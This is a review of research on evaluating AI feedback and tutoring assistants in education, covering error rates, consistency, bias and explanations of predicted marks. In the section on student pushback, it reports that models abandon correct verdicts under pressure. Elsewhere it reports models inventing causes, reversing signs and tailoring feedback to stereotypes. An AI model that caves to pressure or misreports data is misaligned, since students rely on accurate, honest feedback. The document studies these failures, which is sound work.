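# Evaluating AI Feedback Assistants in Education: Reliability, Safety and Helpfulness

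## What AI feedback assistants are and what can be evaluated

An AI feedback assistant is software that uses a large language model to comment on a student's work or help the student through a task. The language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to answer written requests, writes the text. The software around it controls what goes into the model and what reaches the student. Schools and universities adopt these assistants largely because teachers are short of time. Gohr, Lawn and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics*, note that students often wait one or two weeks for comments on hand-marked proofs, if their homework is marked at all. Without automated feedback, students in a lecture course of several hundred often get no individual comments.

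### One exchange, from answer to reply

A mock exam in introductory statistics at LMU Munich shows the process in its simplest form. One question listed the mean, the median, the standard deviation and the mode, and asked students to tick every measure of central tendency, or number that describes the middle of a data set. The standard deviation is not one, because it measures how spread out the data are. Several students ticked the mean and the median but missed the mode.

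When such a student requested feedback, the exam platform assembled a prompt, the text that goes into the model. According to Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025) in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, the prompt contained the task, the student's answer, the lecturers' correct solution, the scoring guide, and standing instructions on tone and role. OpenAI's GPT-4 returned a comment of a few sentences, which no teacher saw before the student read it.

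Other systems put more work into the marking scheme. Gohr and colleagues at Imperial College London built one that uses a first request to the model to turn a general mark scheme into a paragraph specific to the question. A second request combines that paragraph with the question and the student's proof, and instructs the model to write concise feedback without a grade or a corrected solution. For the version that students used, the team also had a model work out solutions in advance, which improved the feedback and kept costs down. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) describes a system for essays that splits the task into more steps. For each item in the rubric (the list of marking criteria) in turn, the model picks out the relevant sentences, gives a rationale and then a verdict, and only then drafts a comment.

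Feedback assistants get course material through retrieval. The software searches a store of lecture notes and assignment sheets for passages close in meaning to the student's question or submission, and adds them to the prompt. The pipeline in *A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality* (2026) does this for written assignments. *Tutor, Not Solver* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes PeteChat, a conversational version that Purdue University developed for its Python courses. PeteChat is designed to show students which course documents a reply draws on and how recently staff updated them.

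An assistant may also include checks on the question, the reply or both. PeteChat is designed to compare each question with a register of open assignments and, if there is a match, to give hints instead of full solutions. A separate filter catches inappropriate or non-academic queries. The Imperial deployment has a content-moderation step for harmful material. None of these checks is designed to catch a polite but incorrect explanation of the median, so an institution that wants to know how accurate its assistant is has to test that separately.

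### Written feedback, dialogue and comments on data

The Munich and Imperial systems produce written feedback, with one comment on each finished piece of work. Sometimes this kind of feedback goes through a person first. The prompt in *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026), for instance, produces a draft of two or three sentences for a teaching assistant to work from. PeteChat is a tutor, an assistant that works in dialogue. Each of its replies depends on the conversation so far, and a student who dislikes a hint can keep asking for the answer.

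Another kind of assistant comments on performance data. *AICoFe* (2026) describes a system whose prompts combine average rubric scores from teachers and peers with the assessors' written observations. Theyystem removes identifying details before sending anything to a commercial model provider. Because the prompt contains scores and remarks about the work but not the work itself, an evaluator has to check whether the comment matches those scores.

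Computer tutors are much older than language models. Cognitive Tutor guided pupils through algebra, Andes guided physics students at the US Naval Academy, and AutoTutor held conversations with students. Specialists wrote the rules, subject knowledge and feedback by hand, which made these systems slow to extend. Gohr and colleagues recount that adding a problem to a system like Andes required both a subject expert and a knowledge engineer, and that every change meant retesting the old rules. Students also had to enter their work through a structured interface. But an instructor could read each hint before any student saw it.

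A language model removes most of the work of writing comments and can respond to ordinary prose, but it produces its comments only after a student submits something. Herklotz and colleagues reproduce three comments given to students who had all missed the mode. Only two of the comments explain what central tendency means. Nobody can check every comment such a system might produce, so evaluators test a sample and generalize from it.

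### What feedback is supposed to contain

Most of this research relies on a model of feedback that predates AI feedback assistants. *The Power of Feedback* (Hattie and Timperley, 2007) defines feedback as information about aspects of someone's performance or understanding. Its purpose is to narrow the gap between a student's current level and their goal, so it should answer three questions: Where am I going? How am I going? Where to next?

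An answer to any of these can work at four levels. For the student who missed the mode, illustrative comments might run as follows.

| Level | What the comment is about | Sample comment |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Whether the work is right | "The mean and the median are right, but the mode is a measure of central tendency too." |
| Process | How to do work of this kind | "Sort the options by their job: does this number locate the middle of the data or describe its spread?" |
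| Self-regulation | How to check and steer one's own work | "Before you submit, return to each option you left blank and give yourself a reason for leaving it out." |
| Self | The student as a person | "You're a natural at statistics!" |

Hattie and Timperley rank feedback at the self level as the least effective, because praise of the person contains little information about the task. Task comments help, particularly when they correct a misreading, but the benefit often does not carry over to other questions. In one study Hattie and Timperley cite, students improved only on the questions that had received comments. Process and self-regulation comments are more likely to help students with the next problem.

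The Munich comments look unbalanced by that ranking. Herklotz and colleagues coded 276 of them, on four exam questions. Nearly all (97%) explained why the answer was right or wrong, and 60% contained something at the process level. Self-regulation advice appeared in 21% and made up 4% of the text. Praise or other remarks about the student appeared in 68%. Some of the praise came from the platform's standing instructions to use "positive, motivating language".

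### Reliable, safe and helpful

Claims about these products often use the words "reliable", "safe" and "helpful", which need separate definitions. An assistant is reliable when its statements about the subject and the student's work are true, it gives equivalent feedback on the same work each time, and its explanations match the data behind them. It is safe when it does not expose students to harmful content, foster emotional dependence or overlook signs of distress. It is helpful when students can do more on their own after using it.

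One Munich reply shows that feedback can be true and kind without helping a student understand the material. A student had ticked all three correct options. The reply offered praise, repeated the three terms and ended with "You solved this task correctly. Keep it up!" But a student who left out the standard deviation by luck would tick the same options as one who knew why it did not belong, and this reply would leave the lucky student as unsure as before. A second student with the same answer was told that the standard deviation measures dispersion, and a third also got a short explanation of what both concepts mean.

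An assistant can also help too much. A complete, accurate and inoffensive solution to a homework problem can still deprive the student of practice. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, describe such replies as harmless as assistance but harmful as teaching.

The thin Munich comment may still have been useful to a student who already understood the topic and needed only confirmation. To know whether a comment was useful, evaluators have to find out what happened to the student, because they can't tell from the wording.

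### Five levels of evidence

Adak and colleagues' October 2026 survey covers research on conversational tutors that use language models, up to the end of August that year. They coded 88 studies and assigned each a level based on the strongest claim about learners that it supports. The examples in the table apply these levels to the missed mode.

| Evidence level | Example | Studies at this level or higher |
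|---|---|---|
| 1. Reply properties | The comment correctly identifies the mode as missing | 88 |
| 2. Teaching quality | Teachers with a rubric judge that the comment guides the student well | 76 |
| 3. Later behaviour | The student goes back and corrects the answer | 27 |
| 4. Measured learning | The student does better on a later test, without the assistant | 10 |
| 5. Transfer or retention | The student classifies an unfamiliar measure, or still knows the answer a month later | 1 |

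The number of studies drops steeply after the second level. Researchers have mostly shown that tutors produce replies that look like good teaching. Only ten of the 88 studies measured whether people learned, and only one tested transfer to new material or delayed retention.

Adak and colleagues caution that the levels rank claims, not the quality of studies. A careful study of teaching quality can be better research than a sloppy study of learning, even though the latter aims at a stronger claim. The counts are also not a failure rate, because some of the 88 papers had other goals, such as building simulated students. A fairer denominator is the 62 studies that gave the tutor an explicit teaching strategy, of which, again, ten measured learning.

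A study can reach the fourth level whatever its result. One of the ten studies tested a tutor named Ruffle&Riley and found no significant short-term advantage over reading. Student satisfaction is not one of the levels. In the Munich end-of-term survey, 93% of respondents rated the comments rather or very useful, which suggests that students won't ignore the tool but does not measure what they learned.

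### Randomized trials and effects in standard deviations

Students usually improve over a term whatever software they use, so a rise in scores after an AI assistant is introduced is weak evidence that it helped. A randomized trial assigns students by chance to either the assistant or an alternative. With enough students, the two groups will be alike on average in ability, motivation and everything else, including traits nobody recorded. If their later scores differ by more than chance would produce, the assistant is the likely cause. The result depends on the alternative, because an AI assistant may raise scores more than no feedback does but less than a teaching assistant's comments do.

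A study's level of evidence depends on the outcome it measures, not on whether it is randomized. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* reports a randomized trial whose outcome, according to its title, is revisions, which count as later behaviour. Random assignment strengthens the case that the feedback caused the better revisions. To claim that students learned to write better essays, researchers would need to assess a later essay written without help.

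Tests use different scales, so researchers report effects in standard deviations (SD), the same measure of spread that the Munich students had to exclude. The calculation is short:

effect = (average score with the assistant − average score without it) ÷ SD of the scores

The SD here combines the spread of scores within each of the two groups. Suppose students with an assistant average 62 points on an exam, students without it average 60, and the SD is 20 points. The effect is 2 ÷ 20, or 0.1 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of that size moves a student from the 50th percentile of the class to about the 54th.

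Research on feedback in general indicates how large its effects can be. *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) combined 435 studies and found an average effect of 0.48 SD, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to roughly the 68th. Hattie and Timperley had earlier put the average at 0.79 SD. The later analysis dropped studies that the earlier synthesis had counted more than once, as well as studies that had no educational setting or lacked usable data. It also found a smaller average effect in studies with a comparison group (0.42 SD) than in studies that only compared students before and after feedback (0.63 SD).

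The effects behind these averages vary widely, and about one in six was negative. Rewards and punishments produced 0.24 SD and plain correction 0.46 SD. What Wisniewski and colleagues call high-information feedback produced 0.99 SD, though from only 42 effects. These figures don't justify expecting a similar effect from a language model, because half the effects date from 1985 or earlier and the high-information category requires advice on self-regulation, which made up 4% of the text in the Munich comments.

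## Accuracy and consistency of feedback

In Wisniewski and colleagues' analysis, the feedback with the largest effects covered what went wrong, why, and what to do next. Each of these parts can be wrong, so a detailed comment has more room for error than a tick or a cross.

### Four kinds of error

Suppose a student solves 2(x − 3) = 10 as follows.

- Line 1: 2x − 3 = 10
- Line 2: 2x = 13
- Line 3: x = 6.5

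The 2 should multiply both terms in the bracket, so line 1 should read 2x − 6 = 10, and the correct answer is 8. Lines 2 and 3 contain no new mistakes. An assistant can get its comment wrong in four ways.

| Error | Sample comment | Why it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a wrong answer | "Well done, x = 6.5 is correct." | The answer is 8. |
| Rejecting a right answer | To a classmate who divided both sides by 2 and got x = 8: "Not quite. You have to expand the bracket." | Dividing first is a valid method. |
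| Placing the error in the wrong step | "Your mistake is in line 2, where you should have added 6." | Line 2 follows correctly from line 1. |
| Explaining a correct verdict falsely | "Line 1 is wrong, because you must always divide before removing a bracket." | Line 1 is wrong, but there is no such rule. |

If a feedback assistant writes "well done" on a wrong answer, the student has no reason to check it again. If it reports a mistake in line 2 when the arithmetic there is correct, the student may look for an error that doesn't exist. If it invents a rule about dividing first, the student may keep using that rule in later work because the rest of the comment is accurate.

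Real systems make these errors. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), a study of how computer science students respond to tutors they take to be human or AI, an AI tutor accepted a student's claim that some code kept only text strings, when it actually discarded them. *WIP* (2025), a work-in-progress paper on a circuit-analysis tutor built on GPT-4o, quotes a student whose answer the tutor marked wrong even though it matched the one displayed as correct.

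In *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026) studied misplaced errors by giving GPT-4 and GPT-5 worked solutions to maths problems and asking them to identify the first wrong step. One solution was about the number of good days left in a 30-day month. Human annotators placed the first error at step 2, where the solution subtracts 24 days from 30 and builds on the result. GPT-4 flagged a miscount at step 5, which was a real mistake but not the first one.

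Neither model named the right step in more than 10% of flawed solutions, but that figure probably understates their ability. The benchmark numbers its steps from zero, so a model that counts from one is marked wrong even when it finds the error. On a problem about tan 315°, for example, GPT-4 criticised the false claim that the annotators had marked, but lost the point because it called it step 3 and they called it step 2.

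Both models assessed solutions more accurately when they could solve the problem themselves. On the harder of two problem sets, GPT-5 assessed 70.5% of solutions correctly when it had solved the problem and 24.6% when it had not. Giving an assistant the correct solution, as the lecturers in Munich did, should therefore help.

### The Munich statistics exam

Seventy students sat the Munich mock exam in January 2024. It had 38 questions and had been the real exam a year earlier. A 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote 2,389 comments on the students' answers.

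Herklotz and colleagues defined errors broadly, as anything that might mislead or confuse a first-semester student. One of them, who also grades the real exam, read all 2,389 comments and flagged the faulty ones. A second author checked the flagged comments. The two disagreed on eight and changed five flags after discussion. In the final count, 167 comments (6.99%) contained at least one error. Because the second author checked only flagged comments, the count probably leaves out errors that the first reader missed.

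Many of the 167 errors came from misreading the exam, including 64 on two questions. One question asked for quartiles from a new table, but in 34 comments the model used the table from an earlier question. The other involved a variable that recorded whether a household had any children, and in 30 comments the model treated it as the number of children.

The lecturers' solutions could even cause errors. Ten students correctly wrote that households spend an extra 0.3021 euros on holidays for each extra euro of income. The comments treated this as wrong and gave the figure as 30 cents, apparently because the solution was in cents. In 14 comments on chi-squared, a measure of association between two categorical variables, the model displayed the formula from the solution and then explained a different one.

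Other errors concerned the statistics. Six comments implied that Spearman's correlation, which works on ranked data, is only for continuous measurements. A few contained invented details, such as birds and fish in a table about cats and dogs.

Herklotz and colleagues distinguish errors that students will readily spot from errors that give them a false idea without their noticing. For example, a student who typed "0.30 euros" can see that 30 cents is the same amount, but a student in a first statistics course is unlikely to spot the mistake about Spearman's correlation.

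Errors were also much more common in comments on wrong answers, where students most needed help. Of the 167 faulty comments, 137 responded to wrong answers. About 11% of the comments on wrong answers were faulty, compared with 2.6% of the comments on right ones. To explain a mistake, the model has to work out what the student did, while a comment on a right answer can mostly repeat the solution.

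An error rate of 7% sounds low until one counts comments per student. If errors struck independently, the chance that a student with 38 comments would meet at least one is:

1 − 0.93³⁸ ≈ 0.94

So about 94% of students would see at least one error in their feedback. The independence assumption is not quite right, because students with more wrong answers receive more comments with errors. At the separate rates above, the chance of seeing an error would be 63% for a student who got everything right and 99% for one who got everything wrong.

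It is harder to say whether students with identical answers got comparable guidance, because Herklotz and colleagues compared such comments closely on only one question, about central tendency, and did not measure how much they varied. The comments they reproduce agree on what was right and wrong, but only some explain the concept, as with the comments to students who missed the mode. Herklotz and colleagues see this as a bigger problem for students who answered wrongly, because some of them do not get an explanation they need.

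### Error rates in newer models

*Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to the Munich count. Sixty students in a computer graphics course at King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia let Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 mark their handwritten midterm exams. AlGhamdi, who teaches the course, then checked the 400 comments on 20 of the exams and judged 95% accurate, 3.2% partly accurate and 1.8% wrong.

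Six of the seven wrong comments were on a single question, which asked for a drawing. Among the 380 comments on the other questions, one was wrong and seven were partly accurate, a combined rate of about 2%. Even at that rate, 54% of students would receive at least one flawed comment over 38 questions, by the same calculation as before.

The two studies' error rates of 7% and 5% do not show an improvement, because the subjects and definitions of error differ, handwriting is harder to process than typed answers, and AlGhamdi coded the comments alone. Some of the remaining errors occurred when the model gave credit for a keyword without checking that the student understood the idea. In others, it read a crossed-out choice on a multiple-choice question as the student's final answer, or let stray notes on the page influence its comments on a drawing.

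AI models have clearly become better at solving problems. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 200 problems about trusses, the frameworks of straight bars that hold up bridges and roofs. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 97.0% and the weakest solved 64.5%. In an earlier evaluation that the paper cites, which used different questions, GPT-4 solved only 14% of the problems in statics, the branch of mechanics that covers trusses.

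The same models also did well at checking work. Apostolakis and colleagues generated student solutions with one deliberate mistake each, and asked each model whether the work was correct and, if not, which step went wrong first. The models got both parts right in 90.4% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the type of mistake. They treat these figures as an upper bound. The solutions were typeset in numbered steps, and the mistake was nearly always in the same position, which made its location partly guessable. The researchers also didn't grade the explanations, so a model could get full marks with a wrong explanation.

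Results are weaker where the model is small or the task is messier. *EduGuard* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming tutor built on the small model Llama-3.1-8B. The tutor breaks each draft reply into claims, and a second model checks every claim against course material. If too many claims are unsupported, the tutor writes a new draft. On 600 questions written by instructors and teaching assistants, 90.1% of replies were correct and 4.9% of claims lacked support. On 150 questions from public forums, where students often leave out part of their code, correctness fell to 86.7% and unsupported claims rose to 6.8%. Without the claim checker, the rate of unsupported claims nearly doubled.

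Feedback on programs can also be a test case, an input meant to expose a fault in the student's code. A correct program should pass it. In *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (2026), 66% of the AI-generated test cases exposed a fault and passed a correct program. Another 24% also failed the instructors' own solution, so a student who trusted them would be trying to satisfy a faulty test. The remaining 10% exposed no fault in the student's program.

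The best current models solve most introductory problems and find single mistakes in tidy work. They still have trouble with drawings, crossed-out answers and incomplete code, all of which are common in student work.

Feedback can give students a false impression of their work even when each comment is accurate. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) compares teachers' comments with those of three models, DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemini. The models mostly listed what an answer did or did not mention, without diagnosing the source of the mistake. Teachers' tone became warmer as grades rose, which gives students a clue to how they are doing, while the models' tone stayed positive whatever the grade.

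### What wrong feedback does to learners

Researchers know more about how often feedback is wrong than about how those errors affect students. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* cites earlier work in which errors in AI feedback harmed learning, and Hossain and colleagues cite a study in which wrong feedback affected students' behaviour and confidence.

*A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* shows only an association between the quality of feedback and student results in a live course. Programs that received valid test cases went on to pass the most tests, and programs that received faulty or empty ones did substantially worse. The bad test cases may have misled students, but a badly broken program may also be harder to write a good test for, and the student who wrote it would be likely to do worse whatever the feedback. Separating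 these explanations would require assigning faulty feedback at random, which few teachers would allow unless it was corrected quickly.

The effect of a tutor's mistake depends largely on whether the student notices it. Herklotz and colleagues suggest that a student who confidently spots an error may learn from the extra time spent on the question. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, students who noticed a mistake rated the tutor lower but usually explained the mistake away, especially if the tutor admitted and corrected it. They reacted similarly to tutors they believed were human.

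An AI tutor accepted a student's wrong claim about text strings. The student called the mistake "expected" but noticed it only after the tutor displayed sample answers. This is one case, but it supports the easy precaution of showing the instructor's solution next to the AI comment.

### Consistency across repeated runs

Feedback is accurate if its comments are correct, and consistent if they agree with each other. Comments can be consistent but inaccurate, as were the 30 Munich comments that treated "any children" as a number of children.

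Suppose an evaluator submits the same algebra solution ten times, and the assistant accepts it eight times and rejects it twice. The assistant gives the same verdict in 29 of the 45 possible pairs of runs (28 pairs of acceptances and one of rejections), an agreement rate of 64%. This rate is the same whether the solution is right or wrong, but the assistant's accuracy is 80% if the solution is right and 20% if it is wrong.

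AlGhamdi's study shows that a model's total marks can be consistent without being accurate. Claude Opus 4.6 graded 15 papers twice, a week apart. The two totals for a paper differed by an average of 0.78 marks out of 20, and no paper crossed a grade boundary. But the first run differed from AlGhamdi's own marks by an average of 1.45, mostly because the model was too generous, and the second run was also too generous. On the drawing question, however, the two runs gave the same mark to only five of the 15 papers.

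Older models graded far less consistently. AlGhamdi cites an experiment by Flodén in which ChatGPT 3.5 changed the letter grade in 40% to 45% of repeated gradings. However, these figures all concern marks, not the explanations that come with them.

In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google measure correctness and consistency together. Their benchmark has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times.

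Their single-try score is ordinary accuracy, the share of runs that are correct. The strict score is the chance that a model answers all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. For example, if a model answers one question correctly in five of six runs, its single-try score on that question is 83%. Its chance of being right four times out of four is 33%, because only five of the 15 ways to choose four of the six runs leave out the failure.

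| Model | Right on a single try | Right four times on one question | Right four times on all four variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 85.8% on the strict score. GPT-6.2 Astra's first two scores are almost identical, so when it gets a question wrong, it nearly always gets it wrong every time. A school that ran each comment twice and looked for disagreements would miss those errors. The same check would catch many of GPT-6 Luna's errors, because its answers vary much more between runs.

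Small changes to a question also affect whether a model fails. Among the 12 best models, most of the families with any failure had failures on only one of the four variants. An assistant that passes a test on last year's problem sheet may therefore fail on this year's.

These percentages are not error rates for classroom feedback. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. Individual human testers also made mistakes, getting 90.8% right on the original question in each family.

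The settings a vendor chooses can matter as much as the model. Lowering Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning setting from high to low cut its strict score on mathematical and rule-following questions from 97.5% to 55.1%. Evaluation results at one reasoning setting therefore do not carry over to a lower one.

### When a student pushes back

An AI tutor can assess an answer correctly and then change its assessment because the student objects, for example by insisting that x = 6.5. This is sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user or giving in to pressure when the user is wrong. Apostolakis and colleagues cite earlier research in which a user's suggested answer shifted models' accuracy by up to 15 percentage points in educational settings.

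Their own experiment tests the opposite case, in which a student insists that correct work is wrong. Each model received a flawless truss solution and a message in which the student claimed that friends, the professor and the answer key all had a different result. The student asked where the mistake was and did not want to hear that the work looked right.

To separate sycophancy from inability, Apostolakis and colleagues looked at the problems each model had solved on its own. Gemini 4 Argon rejected the correct solution to 1.6% of these, and GLM-5.3-Flash rejected 50.0%. The ten proprietary models together rejected 12.4%, and the three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, rejected 34.6%.

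A model's skill at solving problems was a poor predictor of how it would behave under pressure. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5% of the problems, the second-highest rate, but confirmed only 78.0% of the correct solutions. It was also 19 percentage points less likely to stand by solutions to newly written problems than solutions to textbook problems. If other subjects show the same pattern, students working on their own teacher's questions face a greater risk of this failure than students working on textbook problems.

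Successive Google models have confirmed more of the correct solutions, from 70.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 89.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 98.5% for Gemini 4 Argon.

The experiment's designers acknowledge that they never asked a neutral question about the same correct work, so some of the rejections may reflect a general tendency to find fault. They also used only one wording and ran each problem once.

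A tutor that never changed its verdict would do very well on this test, but it would be infuriating when the student was right. A fuller test would include both students who are right and students who are wrong, make them equally insistent, and check whether the tutor changes its verdict only when the student's mathematics is correct.

### Feedback in other languages

There is little evidence on how accuracy varies by language, and most of it concerns grades. AlGhamdi describes a study by Grévisse in which GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro graded 2,288 short answers by medical students in Luxembourg, nearly all in French or English. The language of an answer explained only 2% to 4% of the variation in grades. This is somewhat reassuring, but similar average grades do not prove equal accuracy, because grades that are too high can offset grades that are too low. French and English are also among the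 languages with the most text for models to learn from, so the result may not hold for other languages.

The students in AlGhamdi's own course wrote in a mixture of Arabic and English, and the comments on their written answers were nearly all accurate. The study had no matching set of English-only papers to show whether the mixture made the comments less accurate. Hossain and colleagues included 60 questions that mix Bangla and English, as students in South Asia often do, but their main figure of 90.1% covers all 600 questions together. In Munich, some German comments contained English words or misspelled German terms. Herklotz and colleagues counted these as errors, though they are less serious than a false explanation of correlation.

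A school that teaches in another language could run its own test by having a teacher translate a few dozen answers with known mistakes, then comparing the assistant's error rates in the two languages.

### The same work from different students

Consistency also means that the same work should get equivalent feedback regardless of who wrote it. Researchers audit a model for this by submitting identical work many times and changing only the information it receives about the student.

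In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked four models to comment on 600 persuasive essays by eighth-grade pupils. Some prompts included no information about the pupil, and others added one sentence, for example that the pupil was Hispanic, had a learning disability or was unmotivated. They then identified the words that became more common in the comments under each description.

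The changes followed stereotypes. When the prompt described the pupil as an English language learner, comments focused more on spelling, tense and apostrophes and less on evidence and argument. Pupils described as Hispanic got similar corrections to their English, although the prompt contained no information about their language skills. A comment on an essay about community service urged a pupil described as Black to consider how it could empower "you and your peers as young Black leaders". Pupils described as White got more criticism of their claims and evidence, which helps a writer improve an argument.

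The models were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 3, all now old. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr et al., 2026) tested five AI tutors, including the newer GPT-5-mini, in conversations with a simulated student about maths, physics and chemistry. Another model scored the tutors on criteria such as whether they recognised mistakes and gave usable next steps.

Zhao and colleagues measure each gap between groups on a scale from 0, where neither group came out ahead more than the other, to 1, where every difference favoured the same group. They treat 0.10 as large enough to matter. The more capable tutors were no fairer than the weakest one. The biggest gaps arose in physics, when the prompt mentioned the student's first language or immigration background. For first language, the gap was 0.28 with a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.21 with GPT-5-mini. Gaps by gender and family income were generally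 smaller.

These summary figures omit the direction of each gap, so they show that tutors treated groups differently but not which group was taught better. The simulated student is another limitation, because real learners make different mistakes and ask for help in different ways.

Treating students differently is sometimes good teaching. In Munich, students who scored zero on a question got explanations of the underlying concept more often than students with full marks. This difference was based on their answers and gave more help to those who needed it. More generally, differences in treatment should be based on students' work or requests, and should not deprive them of substance that others receive.

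For an English language learner, explaining a comment in simpler words while still discussing the argument would pass both tests. Replacing that discussion with a list of apostrophe corrections fails the second test, and correcting a pupil's English more often because the prompt says "Hispanic" fails both. For a pupil with a learning disability, short and clear comments may be a reasonable adjustment. But the models that Tan and colleagues tested also tended to advise these pupils to make their own writing shorter and simpler, which lowers the standard for the work.

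In Munich, two students with the same wrong answer got different amounts of explanation by chance, which was neither adaptation nor evidence of bias against a group. Audits have to allow for this variation, because two comments on the same essay will usually differ whatever the prompt says about the student. Differences point to the student's identity as the cause only if they form a pattern across many essays.

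The simplest precaution is to leave identity out of the prompt. Tan and colleagues found that describing the pupil in the prompt often changed the wording of the feedback about ten times as much as pupils' real characteristics did. Names had weaker and less consistent effects than explicit descriptions in their study, but in Zhao and colleagues' physics conversations, a name alone produced gaps of up to 0.21. Even without names or descriptions, an essay can reveal things about its writer. In *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025), replacing words such as "he" with "she" in an essay changed the feedback, and essays with female cues often received more instructions and fewer suggestions.

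## Explanations based on a student's data

An assistant should take a student's quiz scores into account when deciding what to tell them, even though the student's name or background should not affect feedback on an essay. Many learning platforms store quiz scores, submission times and activity logs, and some also store a mark that a statistical model predicts from these records. A language model can briefly explain to the student or teacher what the data mean and what to do next. Besides the subject-matter errors already described, such an explanation can misreport the records, misdescribe the prediction or give advice that the data do not support.

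### Four questions about a predicted mark

Suppose a platform predicts that a student will finish a course with a mark of 62. The average prediction for the course is 70. Three missed quizzes lower this student's prediction by 6 points, two late assignments lower it by 4, and a record of forum posts raises it by 2:

70 − 6 − 4 + 2 = 62

Attribution methods produce breakdowns like this one. The most widely used, SHAP, calculates each input's contribution by averaging its effect over all possible combinations of the other inputs. The language model then puts the breakdown into words, which it might do in any of these ways.

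| Account | What the student reads |
|---|---|
| Faithful | "Your predicted mark is 62, compared with an average of 70. Three missed quizzes lower the prediction by 6 points and two late assignments lower it by 4. Your forum posts raise it by 2." |
| Invents a cause | "Your predicted mark is 62. You have lost motivation since the midterm, which is why you missed three quizzes and handed in two assignments late." |
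| Faithful, but treats a correlation as a cause | "Your predicted mark is 62. Three missed quizzes lower the prediction by 6 points, two late assignments lower it by 4, and forum posts raise it by 2. Make up the quizzes and you will get 68." |

The platform has no data on motivation, so the language model produced the claim about it without evidence. The promise of a 68 is also a mistake, but it is harder to spot because every figure before it is right. In past courses, students who missed quizzes got lower marks, but illness or a paid job may have caused both, and making up the quizzes would not remove those causes. Even the predictive model might not give a 68 to a student with no missed quizzes, because the 6 points compare this student with an average one, who may also have missed a quiz or two.

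An evaluator therefore has four separate questions to ask, and each needs a different comparison.

| Question | What to compare | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Are the numbers quoted correctly? | The text and the student's record | "You missed five quizzes." |
| Does the explanation match the predictive model? | The text and the breakdown | "Your forum posts lowered your predicted mark." |
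| Is the model right about this student? | Predictions and later marks, for many similar students | Students with this record usually get about 75. |
| Would the advised change improve the result? | Students assigned at random to get the advice or not | Students who make up quizzes do no better in the exam. |

Faithfulness is the match between an explanation and the data or calculation it is supposed to describe. It covers only the first two questions, and software can check most of it within seconds. Checking predictions requires waiting for real marks, and checking advice usually requires an experiment.

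### Reversed signs and invented causes

Language models copy numbers well but are less reliable at explaining how those numbers affected the prediction. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) tested this with records from two Portuguese secondary schools. A predictive model flagged students at risk of failing, and five language models explained the flag to each of 100 students, using the three factors with the largest SHAP values. The researchers checked whether each explanation correctly stated each factor's value, its sign (whether it raised or lowered the risk) and its rank in importance.

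| Language model | Values correct | Signs correct | Order correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.9% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.5% | 91.7% | 93.7% |
| Mistral Large | 95.3% | 88.0% | 83.3% |
| Ministral 14B | 93.5% | 72.1% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.0% | 71.0% | 57.3% |

Most sign errors across the study's four data sets, which also covered credit, employment and law school, presented a favourable factor as a reason for the bad outcome. This can happen when the threshold for flagging someone is low. In the Portuguese data, the predictive model flagged anyone with at least a 10% predicted chance of failing, which was 100 of the 130 students in the test set. For a third of those flagged, all three main factors pointed towards passing. A faithful explanation would have said that the student's record looked good and that the threshold was low. Both Mistral models instead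 presented strengths as risks. Their explanations for students who had never failed a class included the statement "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past".

GPT-4o mini's explanations also included health for 28% of students in fair or poor health and 2% of the others. Nearly half of these mentions presented health as affecting results, although the prompt had stated that the predictive model did not use health.

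Leaving health out of the prompt stopped nearly all of these remarks, but explanations were still less faithful for students in poorer health. These students were more likely to have three favourable factors and still be flagged, so they got more reversed explanations. With health left out, Ministral 14B got 56% of signs right for them and 75% for their classmates. Removing identity from the prompt helps with essay feedback, but it does not fix errors that come from the rest of the record.

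Because the breakdown is available, software can catch many of these errors before a student reads them. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) had one language model list the value, sign and rank that a text gives each factor. Ordinary code compared the list with the SHAP table, and a language model rewrote any text with a mismatch. In one text about a Portuguese student, the check found a wrong rating for how often the student went out, a reversed sign for weekend drinking and two factors in the wrong order. Of 20 explanations for students, 8 had at least one error at first, and 1 did after Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked and revised them. The starting texts were the worst of four batches, which left more room for improvement. The check also has no entry for motivation, so it could miss the invented cause in the example above if the figures around it were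 right.

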